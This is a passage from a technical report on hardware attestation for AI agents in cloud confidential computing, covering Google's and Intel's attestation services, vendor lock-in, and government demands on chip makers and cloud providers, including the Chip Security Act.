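Google also sells a managed service, Confidential Space, which runs customers' containers (programs packaged with everything they need). The software firm cannot supply a whole virtual machine of its own. A Google verifier checks the hardware evidence and issues a token signed by Google. The token is easier to check than a quote, and it shows that Google runs the machine. The relying party accepts Google's check of the evidence, much as an Azure customer accepts Microsoft's.

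### Why a quote alone does not place a machine at Google

A quote does not show who holds the processor. Google's firmware doesn't show this either, because anyone can download it and run it on their own TDX server. The Ritual engineer points out that the resulting quote looks just like one from a Google data centre.

An attacker could therefore trick the company without forging anything. They would buy a server, run Google's firmware and an exact copy of the software firm's agent on it, and present a real quote. Once the company sent the password, the attacker could try to read it from the server's memory with equipment like that used in TEE.fail.

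Google's AMD machines have the same gap. Slides from FOSDEM 2026 list them as using the VCEK rather than the VLEK, whose certificate would name the provider.

In 2026 the Ritual engineer reported that Google was working on a way to tie TDX quotes to its own instances through a processor identifier, possibly by the end of the second quarter. Google now has a public registry of its host machines, so it has very probably shipped the binding in at least that form. A verifier has to consult the registry separately, because Google still doesn't sign the quote itself. A verifier that checks only the quote will continue to accept the attacker's server.

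### The CENSUS test of TDX with an H100

In April 2025, CENSUS tested whether a customer could attest the processor and GPU of one Google machine as a unit. On fourth-generation Xeon processors, each could be attested separately. The engineers verified the TDX quote both with Intel's published collateral and through Intel Trust Authority, and they attested the GPU through NVIDIA's remote service.

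Intel's service was supposed to appraise the TDX and GPU evidence together, but CENSUS found that this did not work on Google Cloud because of compatibility problems. The engineers linked the two themselves. A program in the virtual machine created a certificate and put its hash in the TDX quote. The client verified the quote, then opened an encrypted connection for which it accepted only this certificate, and the program sent the GPU's attestation result over that connection.

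This workaround shows that the attested virtual machine supplied the GPU result. But the program also chose the nonce for the GPU check, so the client had to rely on the program to request fresh evidence from the right GPU. Intel's 2026 sample verdict covers both the virtual machine and the GPU, which suggests that its service has improved since the test.

CENSUS rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave from source and got the same measurement as Intel's signed copy. It could not do this for the TDX module, the software that isolates the virtual machine, because Intel provided no method at the time. The field meant to identify the module's signer was empty, which Intel described as normal when Intel is the signer. Customers therefore had to accept the module's measurement without being able to reproduce it.

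When the engineers used a newer NVIDIA driver than the one in the deployment guide, it crashed the virtual machine's kernel. They also could not divide the H100 into isolated parts for several customers, and they did not establish whether Google, the hardware or the driver was responsible. They found a bug in Intel Trust Authority, apparently an honest mistake, which supports their advice to compare every verdict with the original quote.

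CENSUS compared two ways of holding the disk key for an agent's stored data. An outside key broker can refuse to release the key to an agent that has gone wrong, but the agent cannot start if the broker is unreachable. A key sealed in the machine's virtual TPM lets the agent start without a broker, but nobody outside the machine can withdraw it.

These results come from one cloud before general release, so some of the faults may no longer exist. The firmware was still opaque a year later, when the Ritual engineer described the same limitation.

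### Whether a provider can vouch for protection against itself

Customers often want attestation because they would rather not rely on the cloud provider. If the provider signs the evidence, writes the software that produces it or judges the result, customers still have to rely on the provider's claim that it cannot cheat.

In *Understanding Trust Relationships in Cloud-Based Confidential Computing*, Scopelliti, Baumann and Mühlberg study AMD confidential machines on commercial clouds and conclude that customers still have to trust the provider to deploy secure software and report attestation data truthfully. They rank attestation by how much it covers, starting with the TEE hardware and adding the firmware, the kernel, and finally the whole system with its applications. Each level depends on those below it. At the firmware level, they consider it important that outsiders can rebuild the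 firmware from source. A customer who cannot do so has a gap in attestation at that level, however carefully they measure the agent.

The objection is strongest against Nitro, where AWS supplies both the isolation and the signature. At Azure and Google, a chip maker's key provides some independent evidence, and a dishonest provider would have to cheat through its paravisor, firmware or hardware tables.

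AWS acknowledges in Wilson's slides that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust". The slides list the measures meant to justify that trust: separate hardware, the absence of any login, contractual limits on staff access, and logs of every administrative action. Microsoft likewise has no procedure for giving its employees access to a confidential machine, even at the customer's request.

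Dionna Glaze, who did much of Google's work on firmware transparency before leaving in 2025, calls removing the host from the trust boundary a bad threat model, in remarks quoted by the Ritual engineer. She sees the technology as a way to make forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive, and says a provider that stole from customers could lose a business worth billions if one whistleblower exposed it.

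A reader of the engineer's post asked whether its argument meant that TEEs don't work and everyone should just trust the big clouds. The engineer replied with a narrower claim, that current TEEs fail when an attacker has physical access to the machine, and that large providers keep attackers away from their machines. The reply is consistent, but it concedes that users still have to trust the provider.

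Reputation protects customers only against misconduct that somebody is likely to discover. A physical attack in a guarded data centre needs equipment and several people who know about it, but a malicious firmware build or hardware table might need only one insider with the right privileges. A secret legal order could have a similar effect, and the customer would see nothing unusual in either case. Reproducible builds would make reputation a stronger safeguard, because outsiders could notice a measurement that doesn't match the public source.

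How much the objection matters depends on whom the relying party distrusts. In the payment example, the company may worry mainly about the software firm, which could swap the agent for a program that steals the password. AWS, Microsoft or Google would then be a third party, and its signature would be useful evidence. The evidence becomes circular when the company needs protection from the cloud provider itself.

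| | AWS Nitro | Azure | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | AWS | Intel or AMD for the paravisor; Microsoft's virtual TPM for the customer's system | Intel or AMD; Google for firmware values and Confidential Space tokens |
| Provider's software that the customer must accept | Hypervisor and early boot code | Paravisor and virtual TPM | Boot firmware and hardware tables |
| What an outsider can check of that software | Nothing from the attestation document | OpenHCL's source, but not that it matches the running copy | The firmware binary, but not its source |
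| What shows who runs the machine | AWS's signature | Microsoft's certificate for the virtual TPM | The host registry or a Confidential Space token, but not the quote |
| Provider's own verifier | AWS's key service | Azure Attestation | Google Cloud Attestation |

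## Intel's closed attestation service and the cost of changing vendor

An agent that runs on one vendor's hardware also depends on services that the vendor can close. On 2 April 2025, Intel shut down the online service that checked SGX quotes under its original attestation scheme. Customers had to move to another scheme or go without checks on new quotes.

### Group signatures and the Intel Attestation Service

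Intel first built SGX into personal computers, whose owners might not want every online service to recognise their processor. An ordinary signature would have identified the chip, because each private key has its own public key. Intel therefore used a group signature scheme called Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), in which many processors share one public key but each signs with its own private key. A verifier can confirm that a processor in the group signed, but not which one.

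Each processor holds a secret number *f*, which Intel certifies without learning it. To sign, the processor picks a base *B*, computes *K* = *B*^*f* and sends both values with a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that *K* comes from a certified secret but reveals nothing else about the secret. If the processor picks a new random base each time, nobody can link two of its signatures. A service that needs to recognise returning chips can ask for a fixed base, so each chip produces the same *K* every time.

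Anonymous signatures are harder to revoke. If Intel learns a processor's stolen secret *f*, it can list it, and the verifier rejects any signature in which *B*^*f* equals *K*. If Intel has only a suspicious signature, it can list that signature's *B* and *K*, and each processor must then prove that its secret did not produce them. Intel could have blocked a forger like the TEE.fail bot this way without learning which chip the key came from.

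Customers sent each quote to the Intel Attestation Service (IAS), which checked it and returned a signed report. Intel charged no fee, but commercial users had to request a licence. According to Jesus G., of Intel's customer support, the service checked only the quote, so customers still had to judge the measurement in it. They couldn't check the signature themselves, because the processor encrypted it so that only Intel's service could read it.

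Intel also decided when the service would enforce a firmware update. It postponed enforcement of a 2022 update, aiming to start by 18 April 2023, partly because partners had asked for more time. A cautious customer could not make the service enforce the update sooner.

### Running a verifier without Intel, and the price in privacy

Large enterprises and service providers told Intel they wanted to check quotes themselves. Intel responded with Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), the scheme behind the PCK certificates and TDX quotes in the payment example. DCAP uses ECDSA, an ordinary signature algorithm, and Intel publishes the code as open source. Anyone with the code and Intel's certificates, revocation lists and TCB information can run a verifier.

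Switching to DCAP reduces privacy because a PCK certificate belongs to one platform, so a verifier can recognise the same server each time it returns. Armin, a developer who asked on Intel's forum whether IAS could check the new quotes, accepted that he would lose some privacy by using them. Intel replied that IAS could not check them and that the service provider had to build its own verifier. DCAP encrypts one platform identifier before it leaves Intel's certification enclave, and enclaive explains that a privacy-sensitive operator can use the certificate service's key for this. But the encryption doesn't hide the server from a verifier that receives its certificate.

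With EPID, the customer could not identify the chip, but Intel saw when each customer asked for a verdict. DCAP lets the customer identify the platform, and Intel does not see individual checks if the verifier uses saved collateral. This suits an agent in a data centre, since the relying party usually wants to know which server it is dealing with, but it is worse for somebody who runs an agent on a home computer.

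### The closure of April 2025

Intel's *End of Life Announcement* gave 2 April 2025 as the closing date for every version of IAS and told all active users to migrate. Intel had already restricted access to the development environment, which developers used for testing, from 29 September 2024, about six months before the closing date. The notice describes that restriction as already in force, so it very probably gave customers six months or less, though they may have heard of the plan earlier.

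Intel said that many products that used EPID had passed the end of their servicing lifetime, and that newer ones supported only DCAP. IAS could never check third-generation Xeon Scalable processors, for example. The closure therefore affected operators of older chips. Some could keep their hardware and change their software, but others needed new machines because their processors lacked Flexible Launch Control, a feature that DCAP requires.

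Intel offered two replacements, DCAP and its own verification service, Trust Authority. A system that adopted neither could still run, and its enclaves could still read their stored data, but it could no longer obtain a new report from Intel. A customer who required one before releasing a password would have had to withhold the password. Version 2.28 of Intel's SGX development kit removes the EPID libraries, so developers who update can no longer produce EPID quotes.

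DCAP users still have to follow Intel's timetable, because their verifiers download collateral through interfaces that Intel also retires.

| What Intel ended | Date | Notice or delay |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 of the IAS interface | 10 January 2018 | Ten months after Intel announced version 2 |
| IAS itself | 2 April 2025 | Test access restricted six months earlier |
| Versions 2 and 3 of the service that supplies DCAP collateral | 30 April 2026 | Six months later than first planned |

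In the 2018 case, Intel warned that all calls to the old version would fail. The 2026 change was milder. In *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3*, Scott_R_Intel announced the six-month extension and pointed customers to migration instructions. Verifiers already using the current version needed no change.

Old hardware can also fail attestation without any service closing. Once a product's servicing period ends, Intel stops assessing it for vulnerabilities. At the next round of TCB updates, Intel marks the product in its published table, and its platforms no longer receive a positive result such as UpToDate. This depends partly on how the verifier requests the table, but for an agent operator, the end of servicing is likely to mean the end of useful attestation, even if the server still works.

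### The removal of SGX from personal computers and, later, servers

Intel dropped SGX from consumer processors in 2021, starting with the 11th and 12th generations of Core chips. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, argues that copy protection on desktop computers had not been enough to sustain the technology. One of SGX's main uses was playing Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, for which it kept the film's decryption keys from the computer's owner. Licensed player software required SGX, so someone who replaced an old PC with a faster one could lose the ability to play discs they owned. The software's maker could do little, because it controlled neither the processor nor the disc industry's rules.

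For servers, an Intel support page stated that there were "currently no plans to deprecate" SGX on supported Xeon Scalable processors. On 9 October 2026, Intel announced that the Diamond Rapids generation of Xeons would be the last to include SGX. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, Intel will support existing SGX platforms into the early 2030s and concentrate on TDX, partly for AI agents. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) interprets the decision as an implicit admission that AMD had made the better choice for hosting firms.

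The earlier statement covered only current plans, so it was not a promise. The years of remaining support also make this exit much gentler than SGX's removal from personal computers. But services built on SGX, such as the messaging app Signal's private search for a user's contacts, will eventually have to move. TDX users may also have to make changes, because an SGX enclave currently signs TDX quotes. Servers without SGX will need another signer, and verifiers will very probably have to support a new certificate chain.

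Switching to another product from the same vendor also leaves the dependence on that vendor in place. After the WireTap attack, Phala announced a move beyond SGX and pointed out that its dstack software did not rely on SGX. But dstack's TDX quotes still depended on Intel's PCK, as TEE.fail soon showed.

### What an agent operator has to redo

A customer is locked in when switching to a better supplier would cost more than the customer would gain. The existing supplier can then raise prices or worsen its terms by up to the difference without losing the customer.

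Suppose the software firm in the payment example wants to move its agent from Intel TDX to AMD SEV-SNP. The agent is easy to move because both technologies protect whole virtual machines and run ordinary software. An SGX program would be harder to move because its developers had to split it into trusted and untrusted parts. Most of the firm's work would be rebuilding the attestation evidence and the decisions that other people base on it.

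| What the firm or its customers must redo | Difference between TDX and SEV-SNP | What is already portable |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement format | TDX has a launch measurement and four runtime registers; an AMD report has one launch measurement | The hash algorithms and the agent's own files |
| Reference values | The same agent image produces different hashes | Common file formats, but not the values |
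| Data encrypted to a chip | Another chip cannot derive the key | Data under a key held outside the machine |
| Key-release rules | Intel gives a status such as UpToDate; AMD customers set minimum firmware versions | The use of nonces and public keys in evidence |
| Verifier code | Different report layouts, certificates and collateral | Standard certificates and signed verdict tokens |
| Approved-hardware lists | Intel's PIID identifies a platform; AMD's report gives a chip ID | The purchase and custody records behind the list |

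AMD's lack of runtime registers could force the firm to change its design. If the firm had been recording its model in Intel's RTMR[3] after start-up, it would have to include the model in AMD's launch measurement or record it in a virtual TPM, which customers would also have to trust.

Stored data needs the most careful timing when a firm changes vendor. An SGX program can encrypt files with a key derived from its processor's Sealing Root Key, and AMD's chips also offer derived keys. The firm must decrypt such files on the old server and encrypt them again for the new one before retiring the old one, and if the old server breaks before then, the files are lost.

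A key held outside the machine avoids that problem but can create a different dependence. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, by engineers from Manifold Labs and Intel, describes a network that rents AI servers from anonymous owners. Each virtual machine's disk has its own key, which a key broker releases only if Intel Trust Authority approves the TDX quote and the measurements match. The machines attest again about every 72 minutes. Independent validators collect the evidence, but they hold no keys to Trust Authority and must forward it to the network's broker.

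The servers and validators have many owners, but every approval passes through one broker and one Intel service. To move to AMD servers, Manifold would need new images, new expected measurements and another verifier. It would also have to copy customers' data off the old machines while they could still attest, since a machine that fails attestation never receives its disk key. The broker also ties each machine to its owner's network address, so the disk becomes permanently inaccessible if that address changes.

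Existing standards help more with the format of attestation data than with deciding whether to trust it. Certificates and verdict tokens have common formats, and OPAQUE (2026) has announced TRACE, a proposal for portable evidence with AMD and Intel among its backers. But customers still have to determine which AMD firmware is safe and whether a new hash belongs to the same agent. Unmitigated Risk notes that few vendors publish reference values, even though the format for them has matured. It also cites a December 2025 survey in which 84% of respondents named attestation validation as their top challenge. Many firms would therefore struggle to redo this work for a new vendor.

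Much of the work of changing vendor falls on customers who didn't choose the hardware. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software firm needs 400 hours to move from Intel to AMD servers, and each of its 50 customers needs 20 hours to approve new measurements, rules and machines. The total is 1,400 hours, of which customers supply 1,000. If AMD's servers would save the firm the equivalent of 900 hours, the move is worthwhile for the firm but not for the firm and its customers combined. If any customer refuses, the firm has to keep some Intel servers.

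Changing the processor would still leave the GPU half of the evidence dependent on NVIDIA. NVIDIA has announced compulsory API keys, which shows that a supplier can propose new conditions after the sale.

### The status and terms of Intel Trust Authority

Trust Authority is the commercial successor to IAS. Intel launched it in September 2023 as a subscription service that would check machines independently of the cloud provider. CRN's *Intel Launches Service To Verify Proper Handling Of Sensitive Data* described it as part of then-CEO Pat Gelsinger's push to earn more from software and services. In June 2025, two months after IAS closed, Intel made subscriptions free for customers of Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and IBM Cloud (Intel, 2025). The service was still free in August 2026, with optional paid support.

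Intel advertises easy migration between clouds and private servers under a single policy. This is much less useful to a firm that wants to leave Intel than to one that wants to move from Google to Azure and keep Intel's processors. Support for AMD SEV-SNP entered preview in June 2024, but the technologies Intel listed in August 2026 were SGX, TDX, TPMs and NVIDIA GPUs, not AMD's processors.

The service agreement of June 2025 gives customers little protection against another closure:

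- Intel may end the agreement for any reason or none, with prior written notice of no stated length.
- It may change the service or the agreement itself without notice.
- It provides the service "as is" and, with some exceptions, limits each side's total liability to $25,000.
- It may suspend access to comply with local laws, and it does not offer the service to customers living in China.

If a wrong verdict led the company to give its payment password to a thief, the loss could far exceed $25,000, and the agreement also excludes lost revenue and profits. Such terms are common for online services, especially free ones, but they are a poor basis for an agent that cannot work without a fresh verdict. The company should therefore have a second verifier ready.

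Intel has added a safeguard called Faithful Verification, which IAS lacked. A customer can request an audit report showing that the expected code, running in SGX enclaves, produced a particular verdict. The report makes it harder for someone inside the service to fake a result, but the proof depends on Intel's own hardware. Intel will have to rebuild the feature if it moves the service to processors without SGX.

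No evidence suggests that Intel plans to close Trust Authority. The service is free and earns little directly, but it helps Intel sell processors, which gives Intel a reason to keep it. Intel had the same reason to keep IAS until the processors it served became old.

### Whether fewer designs are safer

*Hardware Attestation Could Lock Down the AI Stack Forever*, a short opinion piece in The Vin Patel Dispatch, warns that attestation could become a "hardware moat". If regulators or large customers accept AI work only from attested chips, a new chip maker must build a good processor and also run a certificate system, publish status information and persuade verifiers to accept its root key. Verifiers have little reason to add a root key that few customers use, but few customers are likely to buy chips that verifiers reject.

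Trust Authority's slow progress in supporting AMD fits this argument, since AMD is an established rival with far more influence than a start-up. But Intel has an obvious commercial reason to put its own chips first, and other verifiers accept AMD's evidence. "Forever" is also too strong, because AMD entered this market after Intel, and Intel is now abandoning its older design for one closer to AMD's.

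The argument for a small number of designs is that a relying party whose verifier accepts evidence from several makers is exposed if an attacker breaks any one of them. If each maker has an independent chance *p* of being broken in a given year, the chance of at least one failure among *k* makers is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With an illustrative *p* of 5%, the risk is 5% for one maker and about 23% for five. A new design may have a higher *p*, because fewer researchers have tried to break it.

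This is a good reason not to accept every new chip, but it assumes that close examination leads to safer products. Researchers have attacked SGX since 2017, and Unmitigated Risk attributes many of the flaws they found to using a desktop design in shared clouds. In its account, customers came to depend on the technology after adopting it, and kept deploying it after its weaknesses were well known. Examination protects customers only if the maker fixes the flaw or they can switch vendors.

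Continued outside scrutiny of Intel's chips isn't guaranteed either. Downing (2026) reported in September, in *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw*, that Intel appeared to have suspended its payments to outside researchers without giving a reason. Its new disclosure programme offers no rewards. Academic groups will keep looking for flaws, as they did with TEE.fail, but researchers who depend on bounties now have less reason to study Intel's chips.

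A relying party can get most of the safety benefit of supporting several vendors by accepting one or two well-studied designs at a time and keeping tested reference values and verifier code for another. This preparation costs money every year, but it doesn't expose the relying party to more forgeries as long as its verifier doesn't accept the spare vendor's root key. If Intel closed a service, or if someone extracted a key that made Intel's quotes worthless, the relying party could switch in days instead of starting this work during an emergency.

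## What governments can demand from chip makers and cloud providers

Intel closed its first attestation service for business reasons. A government can also force a chip maker or cloud provider to act against a customer. The United States is well placed to do so because Google, Intel and NVIDIA, the large suppliers in the payment example, are all American. A government could seek five things from such firms.

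| What the state seeks | What it would yield against an attested agent | Who could supply it | Whether outsiders could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chip's signing key, or a certificate for a new one | False evidence, and any secret that a relying party then releases | Intel, AMD or NVIDIA; AWS for Nitro | Hardly ever |
| A signature on altered firmware | Access to the agent's memory | The chip maker, or the cloud provider for its own firmware | Only if the evidence contains a hash of that firmware |
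| A false "good" status | Continued acceptance of a chip or key that should fail | Intel or NVIDIA | Sometimes, by comparing the answers that different customers receive |
| Refusal of service, or revocation | No data, but the agent can no longer get approval | The chip maker or the cloud provider | Yes, almost at once |
| Data from around the TEE | Account records, network traffic and encrypted disks | The cloud provider | Rarely, while a secrecy order is in force |

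No public record shows a government forcing a firm to forge an attestation, sign altered TEE firmware or publish a false status, but governments routinely demand records from cloud providers and restrict who may buy chips. The closest precedents for government demands for keys and signatures involve an email service and a phone.

### Handing over a signing key

In 2013, US investigators wanted data on one user of Lavabit, a small encrypted email service in Texas. They obtained court orders for the private key that protected every user's connection. The owner, Ladar Levison, first supplied the key on paper in type too small to read. The court fined him $5,000 a day until he handed over a usable copy. He then closed the service, under orders not to tell his customers why. In 2014, a federal appeals court upheld the contempt finding on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the government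 may demand such a key.

In *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the Ritual engineer raises a similar worry about processors. The engineer suggests that the US government could make Intel or AMD disclose the signing keys of individual platforms, since both "almost certainly retain the root key material for every CPU they ship", but calls this speculative.

The claim about "every CPU" is too strong for Intel and unproven for AMD. Intel keeps one of each processor's two root keys but says it discards the platform keys of some multi-package servers. AMD appears to keep its chips' seeds, but this is only an inference from how its certificate service works.

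Discarding the keys would not stop a state from forging attestations, because a court that could order Intel to disclose a Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) could presumably also order it to certify a new one. A relying party could not tell the new key's certificate from a legitimate one.

The engineer also argues that the security model fails if one state controls both the cloud operator and the processor's root keys, because it then has the encrypted data and the key to it. This confuses attestation keys, which only sign, with the keys that TDX and SEV-SNP use to encrypt a virtual machine's memory. The processor generates those encryption keys at random, and its maker never receives them. A state with the PCK could impersonate the agent from then on and collect the payment password when the company next released it. It could not use the PCK to decrypt traffic recorded earlier, as long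 as the agent had generated its own session keys inside the TEE.

The engineer's scenario involves a national security letter, a demand for records that the FBI can issue without a judge's approval, usually with an order to keep it secret. The statute that covers communications providers limits these letters to a subscriber's name, address, length of service and billing records, which do not include a chip's signing key. A processor maker also may not count as a communications provider.

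An order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is a likelier route, because US law lets the court direct a "specified person" to give technical assistance in secret. It is conjecture that this assistance could include signing false evidence.

### The Apple order of 2016

In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI open an iPhone 5c used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting. The FBI wanted to guess the passcode, but the phone imposed growing delays between guesses and might erase its data after ten wrong ones. The order required Apple to write and sign special software that removed both obstacles. The FBI could not do this itself because an iPhone runs only system software that Apple has signed.

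The order required Apple to tie the software to the phone's unique identifier so that it would work only on that phone. Apple objected that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, that the government would make the same demand for more phones, and that forcing a company to write and sign code violated its right to free speech.

A US judge was willing to order a company to sign altered software, but the dispute ended without a binding precedent. The day before the hearing in March, the government asked for a postponement because an outside party had shown it another way into the phone. A week later it reported that it had the data, and the court withdrew the order. A magistrate judge in New York had meanwhile refused a similar request, ruling that the All Writs Act, the 1789 law behind both requests, did not give courts this power. The government dropped its appeal in that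 case after someone supplied the passcode.

A similar order would require AMD to produce SEV firmware that lets the host read a confidential machine's memory. AMD could restrict the firmware to one chip by having it check the chip's ID. The state would also need the cloud provider to install the firmware, whereas the FBI already had the iPhone. The provider would have to install it before the agent started or wait for the next restart.

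Whether the relying party could notice the change depends on what the evidence records. An AMD report includes the SEV firmware's version number but not a hash of its code, so an altered build with the current number would look normal. An Intel quote includes a measurement of the TDX module, so a relying party that compared it with published values would see that an altered module didn't match. Google could endorse the measurement of its own altered boot firmware, so the relying party would be suspicious only if it kept a record of past values and questioned the new one.

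### Leaving a stolen key unrevoked

A false status helps only a state that already has a stolen key or a way into a flawed machine. If an intelligence agency had extracted a server's PCK and Intel learned of the theft, the agency would want Intel to leave the key's certificate off its revocation list.

If a government asked Intel to leave a stolen key off its revocation list, Intel could comply without publishing anything untrue, because the list would look the same as if Intel had never heard of the theft. The same is true of a "good" answer from an OCSP server. The government could also ask Intel to delay raising the TCB version it enforces. Intel's default table already trails its early one by 12 months, so outsiders would struggle to tell a delay made for a government from ordinary policy.

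Customers have a better chance of detecting a lie told to only one of them. A revocation list is the same for everyone, so a customer can check a copy against other customers' copies. An OCSP server answers each request separately. If NVIDIA made API keys compulsory, it could identify the customer making each request and answer "good" to one and "revoked" to the rest. But each answer is signed and dated, so two customers who compared contradictory answers for the same period would have strong evidence against NVIDIA, although few customers have any reason to compare.

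### Refusing service to a country or customer

Refusal is the best documented of the five and the hardest to hide. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Microsoft restored the services after Nayara went to court in Delhi. The case shows how quickly a provider may act on one jurisdiction's rules against a customer in another, although it did not involve attestation.

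An attestation service could do the same with less effort. Intel's terms for Trust Authority already allow it to suspend the service to comply with local laws. NVIDIA could revoke the certificates of chips it believed smugglers had taken to China. That might not matter to a smuggler training a model for private use, but an agent running on those chips would no longer pass attestation checks by outsiders.

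### Location checks in exported chips

A bipartisan group of eight US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill would have required AI chip makers to build location verification into their chips before exporting them.

One way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to return a signed reply to a challenge. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a random number to a GPU and receives the signed reply 10 milliseconds later. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the GPU can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. The check works only if nobody else has the GPU's key. Extracting the key, which defeats attestation, would also defeat the location check, because a smuggler could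 leave a copy in Singapore to answer the challenges.

The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is more flexible than the original. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes this version, which accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic on-site audits, and leaves the choice to the Commerce Department. Exported chips would need such a measure within a year of the law's passage, compared with 180 days in the original. Stronger measures might not become compulsory for about four years. Rehman objects that audits on a predictable schedule give smugglers time to move chips.

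If Commerce chose audits alone, attestation would hardly change, but a reporting rule in the same text could matter more. Someone would have to inform Commerce if a check failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden destination, or if there was evidence of tampering, after a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. If the checks used the GPU's identity key, the infrastructure the company uses to confirm that a GPU is genuine would also give the US government its location. The quoted text does not require the maker to revoke a chip that fails, though regulators might well ask for that next.

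The draft also contained limits. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, found that the draft avoided mandatory kill switches, excluded consumer hardware and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. The draft postponed more intrusive measures, such as slowing a chip down remotely, until after a feasibility study.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer, wants to go further. Reuters reported that in 2025 he planned rules to stop chips from booting without a proper export licence. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which he promised a bill for the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, verified before the chip could connect. The agent's GPU would then need a government's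 permission to work, even if no one used it for attestation.

The industry disputes that tracking is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that they could do it, but they put nothing in writing and NVIDIA did not respond when asked to confirm this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes NVIDIA calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and says prototypes already run on H100 chips. A working prototype is good evidence that the method is possible, but weaker evidence that it would resist smugglers who physically control the chips.

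By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. In July, lawmakers had moved to add it and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing protested (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to attach them.

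The AI Overwatch Act, one of the other two measures, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It also targets Chinese firms that use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres. A cloud provider might then have to find out who is behind an agent before renting it a GPU, and attestation quotes don't contain that information.

### China's questions and NVIDIA's denial

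Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA in July 2025 over possible "tracking and positioning" capabilities in the H20, a chip it designed for the Chinese market under US export rules. They asked it to explain alleged back doors. No technical evidence of a back door has become public, and the allegation drew on American proposals to add tracking and on claims about what the chips could already do. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported that NVIDIA published its reply in English and Chinese.

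NVIDIA's reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, denies that its chips contain any of the three and argues that they never should. David Reber Jr., NVIDIA's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official, wrote it, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Reber's main historical example is the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption chip backed by the US National Security Agency. The government was to hold a copy of each chip's key so it could decrypt messages. Researchers found serious flaws, and Reber argues that the back door undermined users' confidence and created a central weakness that adversaries could exploit.

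The comparison also applies to ordinary attestation, because a chip maker that keeps secrets for millions of processors has something like Clipper's key store, even if it stores them only to issue certificates. Attestation keys would only help someone impersonate a machine, whereas Clipper's keys could decrypt messages directly, but both collections are attractive to a thief or a government.

A customer in China may be exposed even if NVIDIA is right that its GPUs have no kill switch. If an agent must attest before it receives a password, revoking the certificates it attests with has nearly the same effect as a kill switch, because the agent can no longer get the password. Outsiders also cannot fully test NVIDIA's denial, since much of the GPU's firmware is proprietary.

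Reber distinguishes built-in controls from optional software that the user controls. In December 2025, NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, a software tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in. According to Faisal, NVIDIA said on 30 November 2026 that it would require neoclouds (firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool, which can track processors for US government audits. If that report is correct, the software will no longer be optional for those firms, but it will still not be a back door, because its existence is public.

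### Records held by the cloud provider

A cloud provider can comply with most legal demands without accessing data inside the TEE. It has the encrypted disk and knows who pays for the virtual machine, when it runs, which addresses it contacts and how much data it sends. In the payment example, these records could show that the agent contacted a particular bank at 9:14 each morning, but not what it wrote. Governments may also be able to get the agent's messages unencrypted from the services that received them.

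The US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, according to the Ritual engineer's post, which calls them routine. Companies may report how many they receive only in broad ranges, so a customer cannot learn from a provider's report whether a letter concerned them. The FBI needs a warrant or a surveillance order to obtain the contents of stored files or communications, so the post goes too far in predicting that someone with a letter will probably get "everything" from the provider's lawyers.

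The CLOUD Act of 2018 established that a provider under US jurisdiction must produce data in its possession, custody or control even if it stores the data abroad. An American warrant can therefore reach an agent's records that such a provider keeps on a server in Frankfurt. The act also allows agreements under which foreign governments send demands directly to US firms. The US Department of Justice told Congress in 2024 that Britain had made 20,142 such requests in about two years, while the United States had sent 63 to British providers. The act does not require these agreements to oblige providers to decrypt data, and Google cannot produce readable records if it has only ciphertext and no key.

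A more demanding order could require the provider to change the environment around the TEE. The Ritual engineer says a provider could capture data at the hypervisor, the firmware supply, the network, or the machine's input and output. The firmware is the most serious of these risks, because a well-designed agent encrypts what passes through the network and disk. Such an order would resemble the one against Apple and raise the same unsettled legal question.

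### The US government's stake in Intel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already promised the company in grants. Of this, $3.2 billion came from the Secure Enclave programme, which funds military chip production and is unrelated to SGX enclaves. Intel described the stake as passive. The government received no board seat or special rights to information, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

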